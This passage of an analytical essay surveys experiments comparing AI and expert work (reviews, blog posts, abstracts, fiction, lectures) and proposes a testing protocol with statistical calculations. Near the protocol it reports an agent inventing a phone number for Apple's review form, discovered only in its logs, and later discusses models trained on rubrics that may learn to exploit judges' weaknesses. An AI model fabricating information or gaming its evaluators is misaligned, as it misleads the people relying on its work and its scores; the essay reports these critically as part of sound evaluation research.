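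The 75% figure is less impressive than it seems, because very good and very bad papers should be the easiest to agree on. If half of them were good and half bad, two reviewers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Two human committees at the NeurIPS conference agreed on roughly three-quarters of papers, including borderline ones. The 75% figure doesn't cover borderline papers, which are the ones editors mostly need help with.

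The AI reviewers also disagreed with one another. The organisers had six models rank the papers for originality, and Qwen and DeepSeek came closest to the human experts. Claude and ChatGPT were more likely to favour papers that no other model ranked highly. In the rankings Zhang and colleagues published, Claude placed one paper third, Qwen placed it 25th, and it didn't appear on the other four lists. Zhang expects that authors may start to tailor their papers to a particular model.

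Paper 742 made the top ten of all six models, but it divided reviewers, whose scores included a 35 and an 81 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a clash between strict reviewers, who wanted absolute rigour in the methods, and lenient ones, who gave credit for an important question and a stimulating conclusion. The rubric allows for both views, with 28 points for methods and 38 for innovation. But 18 of the innovation points are for effective use of AI, so a high score may not mean that a paper was good scholarship.

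### The same text under two labels

If readers give a lower score to an article they know is by AI than to one they know is by a human, the AI article may be worse, or the readers may be prejudiced against AI. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning the true author and the stated author independently.

Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, did this with blog posts that explain research on food policy to non-specialists. They recruited 366 people in 11 countries, mostly well-educated professionals who follow such research. Each person read one post, by either a researcher or ChatGPT-4. A statement before the post named the author, truthfully for some readers and falsely for others. This produced four groups of about 90 people, whose ratings fit a simple formula:

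rating = *a* + *bT* + *cL* + *dTL*.

Here *T* is 1 if AI wrote the text and 0 if a human did, and *L* is 1 if the label says AI and 0 if it says human. The number *b* compares AI and human texts that are both labeled human, so prejudice against the AI label can't affect it. The number *c* compares human texts under the two labels, so it measures only that prejudice. The number *d* measures how the AI label's effect on AI texts differs from its effect on human texts.

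With a human label, the AI posts got ratings about 5% to 6% lower than the human ones. Labelling the AI posts as AI roughly closed this gap. The AI label had no significant effect on the human posts. Most of these results are significant only at the 10% level, so they would be fairly easy to get by chance.

Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers dislike not knowing how a text came about, and that an honest label reassures them. But the AI label, unlike the human one, also said that the researchers had reviewed and edited the text and took full responsibility for it. Readers may have liked that assurance more than the honesty. Neither explanation fully accounts for why the same label didn't help the human posts. Chance may be the best explanation until someone repeats the experiment with more people.

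Prejudice may also be concentrated in some readers. People who had never used AI rated human posts about half a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the label said AI, but there were only about 35 such people in each group. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which Fiedler and Döpke put different labels on identical academic texts in the style of German theses. Readers favoured the texts with a human label, even when the label was wrong. Judging these texts is closer to judging scholarship than rating blog posts is, so testers shouldn't assume from Keenan and colleagues' result that labels are harmless.

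Readers also rated the AI posts lower for visual presentation when they thought a human had written them, although the researchers had given all the posts the same format. Their general impression of the text probably affected their scores for its appearance. This can happen with any rubric, so ten scores from one judge may contain much less information than ten independent scores.

### Editing an abstract that AI wrote

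Hazra and colleagues tested whether labelling a text's source changes how people edit it. They took 45 computer-science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. 297 people with a background in the field each edited three abstracts, either the published ones or the AI's. Only half of them knew the source. Each editor earned a $15 bonus if one of their three abstracts, chosen at random, won over at least two of three reviewers. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing whether AI had written the first draft.

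| First draft by | What the editors knew | Average size of the edit, in characters | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Nothing | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | A human wrote it | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | Nothing | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | AI wrote it | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors changed the human abstracts less when they knew a human had written them, perhaps out of respect for the author. They didn't change AI abstracts more when they knew the source, though distrust could have led them to. The drop in editing from 245 to 211 characters isn't statistically significant, and neither is the rise in acceptance from 70.6% to 77.3%. If the rise is real, heavier editing can't explain it, because the editors who knew the source made smaller changes, though they may have chosen them more carefully.

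Among editors who didn't know the source, those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones, while less experienced editors changed the human ones more. Hazra and colleagues think beginners mistake fluent writing for good writing, and people who have written more papers notice its faults.

The acceptance rates look too high. Reviewers accepted an edited abstract only if they rated it above the published version, so nearly three-quarters of the published abstracts were supposedly improved by an hour's work from someone who was also editing two others. The reviewers knew which version was edited, and that label may have led them to expect it to be better.

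### How often judges guess the author

Blinding protects a comparison only if judges can't work out who wrote what. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI content from human content. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people couldn't reliably beat chance, and in six they concluded that people could. Accuracy on application statements, academic manuscripts and essays averaged 58%, weighted by the number of judges.

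A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 58% accuracy means much less recognition than it seems to. Suppose that judges truly recognise a share *r* of the texts and toss a coin for the rest. Then

*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.58,

which gives *r* = 0.16. On this simple model, blinding fails for about one text in six.

Accuracy varied widely around the 58% average. Experienced surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own specialty were right 54% of the time, and the reviewers of physics proposals were right more than 70% of the time. Two people who rated applicants to a physical-therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, and two poetry critics both picked out the AI's poem. A tester therefore can't rely on the average and has to ask the judges in each experiment for their guesses, preferably after they have given their scores.

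Ramos's statistics probably make people look a little worse at this than they are. Only two of the 24 results on text were significantly above chance, but Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each judge read. With two judges, even an accuracy of 98% has a margin of error stretching from about 33% to 100%, so the two physical-therapy raters don't count as better than chance.

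Accuracy below 50% can also suggest that blinding has failed. University instructors who tried to spot machine translations into Arabic were right only 28% of the time. Unless that was chance among 20 instructors, they noticed a difference between the human and machine translations but confused which was which. Prejudice against AI would then have lowered the human translators' scores.

Judges also detect AI more often when they know it may be present. In one small study, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who got no warning. The editors who compared referee reports for the Harvard study got no warning either. The law professors did know that some answers came from AI, so they were probably more likely than the editors to look for signs of it.

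### Training a model on one author's books

Experts may dislike AI writing because of its usual habits, without consciously recognising that AI wrote it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested what happens when those habits disappear. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, the writers had 20 extracts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. They earned $75 per passage and had no deadline.

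GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on the author's complete works without the passage that the writers and the model had to recreate. The median cost was $81 per author.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages blind. No writer judged their own passages. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

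| Question and readers | Model with instructions only | Model fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Better written: expert writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written: general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style: expert writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style: general readers | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than percentages do. Their ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If a reader chooses the AI passage with probability *p*, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, (*p*/(1 − *p*))². For style, the experts' 74% becomes (0.74/0.26)² ≈ 8.1, close to the published 8.16. The first column of the table reverses this calculation, so the published 0.13 for quality becomes 27%. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon,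 2026) instead counts the majority choice of three experts for each pair. By that measure, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards.

The experts' preferences shifted a lot, but they ended up favoring AI only modestly. The 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from about 52% to 63%. The interval accounts for each expert judging many pairs, but not for the small number of AI passages (only one for each of the 30 authors), so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

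Much of the change seems to come from removing the marks of AI prose. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions as AI-written, and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the experts were much less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more probably AI-written, and clichés explained part of this. General readers didn't share the aversion. They mostly praised flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about voice, imagery and syntax. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, so the difference isn't just that experts are fussier.

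The fine-tuned model had an advantage because it had trained on an author's entire work, while the writers received 20 extracts. Many of the writers had probably read more than that, since they could choose whom to imitate. Both sides also worked from a summary of a passage by the original author, so neither had to come up with the content. The experiment therefore tests style over a page or so, and provides little evidence about whether AI could plan a novel, let alone a work of history.

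It does weaken the common argument that AI lacks some deeper ability if experts reject its work in a blind test, because here an $81 adjustment to the style was enough to reverse the verdict. A historian's readers might reject an AI essay for its clichés, then accept one with the same argument from a model trained on the historian's books. Fine-tuning could make a test of scholarship fairer, because judges would have fewer stylistic clues about who wrote each essay. But it could also make weak arguments harder to notice if readers trust the familiar voice.

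All the judging was blind, so the experiment can't show whether readers would still choose the AI passages if they knew the source. Some evidence comes from interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned a few weeks later that they had preferred AI writing. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognise good prose. Some questioned the criteria they had used, and some decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it, much as Kaufman argues about philosophy. The writers had explained each choice in writing when they made it, so there is a record of their reasons from before they knew the source.

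## How the tests compare and how to design a better one

The twelve tests in this table differ in almost every part of their design, so a win for AI in one and a loss in another may not conflict. The table lists them roughly in order from the shortest work to the longest.

| Test | Work | Human comparison group | Judges | Blind? | Human contribution | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
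| Salinas and colleagues | Legal answers of about 90 words | 16 professors, three minutes an answer | The same professors | Yes | Questions, prompt | Preference | AI won 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | Project plans under 300 words | 8 graduate students and postdocs | 4 senior researchers | Yes, but they often guessed the author | Title, background, goal | Rubric | Level |
| Netland and colleagues | Videos of about 3 minutes | Human-made videos on the same topics | An exam | Not needed | Topics, checks, choice of pictures | Learning | Level |
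| Si and colleagues | Research proposals | 49 researchers | 79 researchers, then 58 | Yes | Topics | Scores before and after the experiments | AI led, then lost its lead |
| King and Worthington | Referee reports | Well-paid reviewers | An AI judge and 3 former editors | Yes | Draft paper, prompt | Preference | Editors chose AI 26 times in 30 |
| First Proof, third batch | Proofs | None | Specialist referees | No | Problems | Correctness | Best system solved 9 of 10 |
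| Fernández-Villaverde | A 12-hour study plan | Professors, from memory | Himself | No | Request, his background | Opinion | Above the "90th percentile" |
| Yamada and colleagues | Workshop papers | Other submissions | Conference reviewers | Yes | Choice of ideas and drafts | Review score | 1 of 3 high enough |
| Wu and colleagues | Conference papers | 15 published papers | 10 specialists | Yes | Topic | Rubric | About level |
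| *Project APE* | Economics papers | 43 journal articles | An AI judge | Yes | A short form | Preference | Humans won 83% |
| Goldstein | A philosophy article | None | Journal editors | No | Thesis, some arguments, edits | Acceptance | Accepted |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Conference papers | None with the same limits | Researchers who had answered the same question | No | Question | Review score | Both rejected |

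### Short work and set questions

AI does better towards the top of the table, where the works are shorter, than towards the bottom. This doesn't establish that AI can match an expert's paragraph but not an expert's paper, because three other differences could each explain the pattern. As the works get longer, the humans get more time, from three minutes for a legal answer to months or years for a journal article. The AI also usually has more to decide for itself, and judges find the work harder to check.

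A few tests suggest that having to choose what to study hurts AI more than length does. Serafin Grundl's agents had to write code and a full report, yet AI judges ranked them above 146 teams of economists who had the same question and data. In First Proof, the best system solved nine out of ten demanding research problems in mathematics. Someone else had set the question in both tests. Si and colleagues asked for only short proposals, but the AI had to find the idea, and its lead disappeared once researchers had done the experiments.

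That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues' agents got their questions from experts and still wrote bad papers. The agents had to decide what would count as a good answer, whereas someone proving a stated theorem knows when the job is finished. Zampa's finding that AI papers did slightly better on well-studied subjects fits this, since earlier papers show what a good one looks like. AI therefore probably does best when the task makes clear what a finished answer is. This conclusion could easily be wrong, because it rests on a handful of tests with different models, judges and comparison groups.

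A clear standard also makes grading easier. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had small language models grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions against a rubric. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge for 0.2%. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained. A task like "review the state of this field" has no official answer, so the choice of judge probably matters much more when grading long work.

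None of the tests in the table varied length and choice of question separately. To do so, testers could have the same historians and the same AI write four kinds of essay: 500 or 5,000 words long, on a set question or one the writer chooses, with time in proportion to length. Suppose the AI wins 70% of the short essays and 65% of the long ones on set questions, but 50% and 45% when writers choose the question. Letting writers choose would then lower the AI's win rate by 20 percentage points, while the longer length would lower it by only 5.

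### A protocol

A better test would go through these steps in order:

1. State the claim, including which meaning of "as good as an expert's" it uses.
2. Fix the comparison group, its time and its tools.
3. Choose fresh topics.
4. Record every human contribution and every attempt.
5. Match length and format.
6. Blind the judges, and ask them to guess the authors.
7. Check facts separately from preference.
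8. Fix the margin and the analysis before anyone sees a result.

Claims tend to get broader as people repeat them. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) quotes Jesús Fernández-Villaverde as saying that Claude outdid the 90th percentile of professors "at least for this kind of task", which was choosing and ordering readings for one student. Without that qualifier, he would seem to be ranking Claude above most sociologists. Kapoor and colleagues describe a compiler written by Claude agents that impressed people who compared it with earlier AI work and disappointed those who compared it with a professional product. With a claim stated beforehand, both groups would have known which comparison to make. A claim about essays, for example, could be "Specialists prefer this system's 3,000-word essays on set questions in Roman history at least nearly as often as essays that lecturers wrote in two days."

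Current practice is weakest in how it handles the human comparison group. The *HumanVQA* audit showed that testers who include humans usually report the humans' score but rarely how much time they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks testers to report any important differences between the AI's test and the humans'. Testers should use the same statistic for the AI and the humans, because otherwise they can compare an AI's best attempt with the average human's and conclude that the AI won.

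Jaffe and Sherburn took more care than most, giving their experts only a high-level summary of the problem during the paid reading time and banning AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. Every test now needs a rule about experts' use of AI, because many use it in their ordinary work. Experts with AI and experts without it are both reasonable comparison groups, but they support different claims.

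A test can give both sides the same conditions and still favour one of them. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) compared an AI with 17 audiologists who interviewed the same simulated patients, with the same briefing and 30-turn limit. But the developers had improved the AI using a rubric that the audiologists never saw. A student who has practised with a marking scheme will usually beat an equally good one who hasn't. Some of the four raters had also conducted interviews for the human side, so they might have recognised their own interviews.

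Fresh topics stop the AI from looking up or remembering an answer. They also protect the blinding, because judges are less likely to recognise the human work. Wu and colleagues favoured highly cited papers for their human examples, which made it more likely that a specialist had already read them.

A log of an agent's work can reveal problems that don't show in the finished product. Kapoor and colleagues' agent made up a phone number when Apple's review form required one, and the researchers found out only when they read its log. They also recommend trial runs to find faults in the set-up, which is sensible as long as testers report those runs along with the rest. Almost every open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or an account of the cost.

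Testers should give the AI and the human experts the same word limit and template at the start, because cutting the human work to length afterwards may damage it. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams, cites evidence that grades rise with length, legible handwriting and legal jargon, so even trained examiners respond to things that have little to do with the argument.

### Choosing and checking the judges

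*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) removed formatting marks, turn counts and length information from the transcripts. It also excluded psychiatrists who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, because they may have a stake in the answer. But these psychiatrists may also be the best at spotting typical AI mistakes, so testers could have them check facts instead.

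Citations make blinding harder. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) showed doctors answers without citations in its main comparison, because the choice of sources could reveal which system had written an answer. But scholarship isn't worth much without citations, so testers of scholarly work should leave them in, convert them all to one style, and accept that some judges will correctly guess who or what wrote the work.

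Averages can hide differences in how well individual judges guess whether AI produced a piece of work. Liu and colleagues' four reviewers ranged from 59% to 88% correct. Testers should ask for guesses after the scoring and interpret them carefully. A judge who finds an essay weak may guess AI for that reason, so correct guesses will go with low scores for AI work even if nobody is prejudiced. To measure prejudice, testers have to assign authorship labels at random, as Keenan and colleagues did with blog posts.

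One judge per work is rarely enough if the score of each work matters. When 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide in a 1968 study that Nagl cites, one professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no disagreement. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures. If one judge has reliability *R*, the average of *k* judges has

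*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

For *R* = 0.58, this gives 0.81 with three judges (*k* = 3) and 0.96 with 17, so the first few extra judges bring most of the benefit. The judges have to score independently, because graders shift their grades towards one they have already seen.

An AI judge costs far less than a specialist, but it can be badly misleading. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested two tools in which several AI agents debate a paper. Havranek and Irsova had built both tools and expected them to write better reports than a single run of a leading model. For 44 economics papers, the researchers who wrote them ranked the three reports on their own work, without knowing which was which, and preferred the single run. Gemini, the only AI judge whose model family had written none of the reports, ranked one of the debate tools first.

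Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it above all three AI reports, while AI judges almost always ranked it last. Knowing that the report came from the journal may have influenced the authors. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason to doubt the AI judge's verdict in King and Worthington's study of referee reports, though not the editors'.

Having people other than the judges check a random sample of claims against the sources is a better test of factual accuracy than asking the judges which work seems more accurate. If the checkers find no errors in 60 sampled claims, the true error rate is probably below 5%, because at 5% they would find none only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Testers should decide beforehand which faults fail a work outright, however much the judges like the prose. An invented source is an obvious candidate.

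### How many comparisons

Suppose that testers want to show that the AI's work is not much worse than the experts', and agree beforehand that a true win rate of 40% or less would be too low. The AI passes this non-inferiority test if the results make such a low rate implausible. The number of comparisons they need is

*n* = (*z*_α + *z*_β)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

Here *p* is the win rate they expect, 50%, and *d* is the margin, 10 percentage points. The other two numbers come from the normal curve. Setting *z*_α to 1.645 gives an AI with a true win rate of 40% only a 5% chance of passing, and setting *z*_β to 0.842 gives an AI that is really equal an 80% chance. So

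*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 155.

These comparisons have to be independent. If each judge makes ten, that judge's taste affects all ten, so the testers have to multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of comparisons per judge and ρ is the correlation between one judge's comparisons. With ten comparisons per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the testers need about 294 comparisons and 30 judges. The works need the same kind of correction, because 294 comparisons that cover only five AI essays mostly measure how good those five essays are.

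With these numbers, the AI passes if it wins at least about 47% of the comparisons. Halving the margin to 5 points would quadruple the number of comparisons needed. Testers also have to say beforehand how they will count ties, for instance as half a win for each side.

Careless judging makes this kind of test easier to pass. Suppose the human work is really better in 80% of pairs, but judges recognise the better work only a fifth of the time and toss a coin otherwise. The AI then wins

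0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44,

or 44%. With enough comparisons it would pass, although the experts had done better work four times out of five. To guard against this, testers can include works whose quality they already know. Jaffe and Sherburn made a deliberately weak submission for each of their tasks, which any serious attempt should beat, and some exam boards give markers hidden scripts with known scores. If the judges can't reliably reject the weak works, a tie between AI and experts means very little.

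The equivalence margin also needs a justification. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos between two practice tests for the GRE, a US entrance exam for graduate schools. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for the tests, because the models might have seen old ones. Among the 2,383 students left after exclusions, those with AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than those with human tutors, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 more. That interval fell within the margin the researchers had set, a quarter of a standard deviation (4.09 points) in either direction, so they declared the two kinds of tutoring equivalent.

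But students with AI tutors gained only 6.15 points more than those who watched the videos, which puts the benefit of a human tutor at roughly 6.7 points. With a margin of 4.09 points, an AI could provide about 60% less benefit and still count as equivalent. The actual interval rules out a shortfall of more than about a third, which is better evidence than the margin required. The researchers couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

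### A 50-minute lecture

Suppose the claim is that first-year students can learn at least nearly as much from AI-written lectures on Roman history as from lectures by experienced university teachers. This is a claim of equal effect, so the main measure is an exam.

Twelve lecturers who regularly teach the subject each draw a topic at random from a list that nobody has seen. Each gets 20 paid hours to write a script and slides, and may reuse old material, as lecturers normally do. The AI gets the same twelve briefs and a fixed computing budget. It submits one script per topic, which nobody edits. Students later receive a list of any errors in the lecture they watched.

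One professional speaker records all 24 scripts so that students can't recognise a synthetic voice, and the slides all have the same design. Since delivery is part of a good lecturer's skill, another group watches the lecturers' own recordings. A fourth group spends the 50 minutes reading a textbook chapter. Each student is randomly assigned one topic and one version. A week later they take an exam written by a historian who has seen the agreed learning objectives but none of the scripts. The exam includes a question that asks students to interpret a source no lecture mentioned.

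A margin of 0.2 standard deviations seems reasonable if the lecturers' version beats the textbook by much more than that. If it doesn't, matching it is no achievement. With the same error rates as before, the variance of the measured difference must be at most (0.2 / 2.487)² ≈ 0.00647. If the AI's true advantage or disadvantage varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.2, that variance is

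0.2² / *k* + 2 / *n*

for *k* topics and *n* students per version. Twelve topics use up 0.00333, so the test needs about 640 students per version, or 2,560 in all, slightly more than in *StudentBench*. With six topics the first term alone is 0.00667, and no number of students would be enough. This is why an experiment with one or two lectures can't settle the question, even if thousands of people watch them.

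Ten specialists also read the twelve pairs of scripts, say which script in each pair they would rather have delivered, and guess who wrote each one. Others check a sample of facts. Twelve pairs are too few for the specialists' preferences to decide the result, but the preferences could show that students had learned equally well from a lecture that specialists found shallow.

### A review article

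A review article summarises and assesses research on a topic, and a good one can take months to write. Testers can avoid paying for that work by borrowing Kirgis and colleagues' design. They find authors who have finished a review that is not yet public, and give the AI only the topic, the journal's instructions and the date the authors stopped collecting literature. The authors declare any use of AI, but some will probably understate it, which would make the comparison harder for the AI.

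To test whether specialists prefer the AI's review at least 35% of the time, which allows a margin of 15 points below an even split, testers need about 69 independent comparisons. If there are too few unpublished reviews for that, three specialists can read each pair, but their verdicts on the same pair won't be independent. The experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. If verdicts split evenly between AI and human, that is a correlation of 2 × 0.71 − 1 = 0.42, which multiplies the number of readings needed by 1 + 2 × 0.42 = 1.84. The test then needs about 126 readings, three for each of 42 pairs. Testers can also plan in advance a separate analysis of reviews that a journal later accepts.

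References need their own check. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) tested literature searches for the same eight projects as Liu and colleagues in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*. They found that 3% of the references from mid-2025 models cited papers that didn't exist, and 64% cited real papers but got at least one detail wrong. A 2026 model made no such mistakes on the one project they tried. Their procedure is easy to copy. They looked up each reference's permanent identifier, then its link, then its title, and compared the details. Reviews also need a check on whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

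Completeness is harder to judge. The researchers' lists and the AI lists in that study overlapped by less than 6%, though Hell and colleagues counted a paper as shared only if it appeared in the same category on both lists. A human bibliography is therefore a poor standard for grading an AI's. Testers can instead combine the references from the human and AI reviews, shuffle them, and have a specialist who has read neither review mark the works that no review of the topic should omit. Each review's score is the share of those works it cites, so neither loses points for omitting a work that the other cited needlessly.

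### Objections

Law examiners have long graded answers without a complete definition of a good one. Under German law, Nagl explains, they must not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued with weighty reasons, even if it departs from the model solution, though they may give a weak argument fewer points. Their experience is relevant to testing AI in history and philosophy, where many scholars would say that no protocol can measure quality because nobody can specify it.

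Judges may not need a written standard. In a study that Nagl cites, attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality, and comparing the answers in pairs recovered the right order better than rubric scores did. A bad rubric can make judging harder. In *RubricBench* (2026), two human judges struggled when they had to apply rubrics that a model had written.

The objection does hold against a single overall score. If social historians prefer the AI's essay and military historians prefer the human one, an average hides this split, so testers should report each group separately. Even within a field, experts disagree about which work is better. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), authors with one accepted and one rejected paper at the NeurIPS conference ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. A panel's preference is evidence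 of what its members value, and a different panel might value something else.

Paying the people involved would cost about $214,000. The specialists for the review articles would cost about $76,000, at $150 an hour and four hours per pair. The lecturers would cost $36,000, and 2,560 students paid $40 each would cost about $102,000. Recording, fact-checking and computing would add to this. The total is large for a university department but small for an AI company, and Marcus and Brundage would allow about $1 million of computing for a single task in their bet. The specialists would work 504 hours, close to the 469 that scientists spent on Kim and colleagues' study of referee reports. A smaller research group can use a wider margin and report that it did.

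Developers may also train their models on a published test. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans by rewarding it for satisfying rubrics, and the model's scores rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The plans may have improved, or they may only have fit the rubrics better. The AI judges' scores were little help in telling which, since Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave scores 1.5 to 2 times as high as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

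Testers can publish the protocol but keep the topics, human works and rubrics secret until the test is over. It's fine for a developer to then train a model to write accurate reviews that specialists like on unfamiliar topics, because that model is better at writing reviews. But the model might learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident writing. Fact checks and an exam a week later are harder to exploit. Secrecy also lets testers reuse the expensive human works whenever a new model comes out, until journals publish the reviews and the next model can read them.
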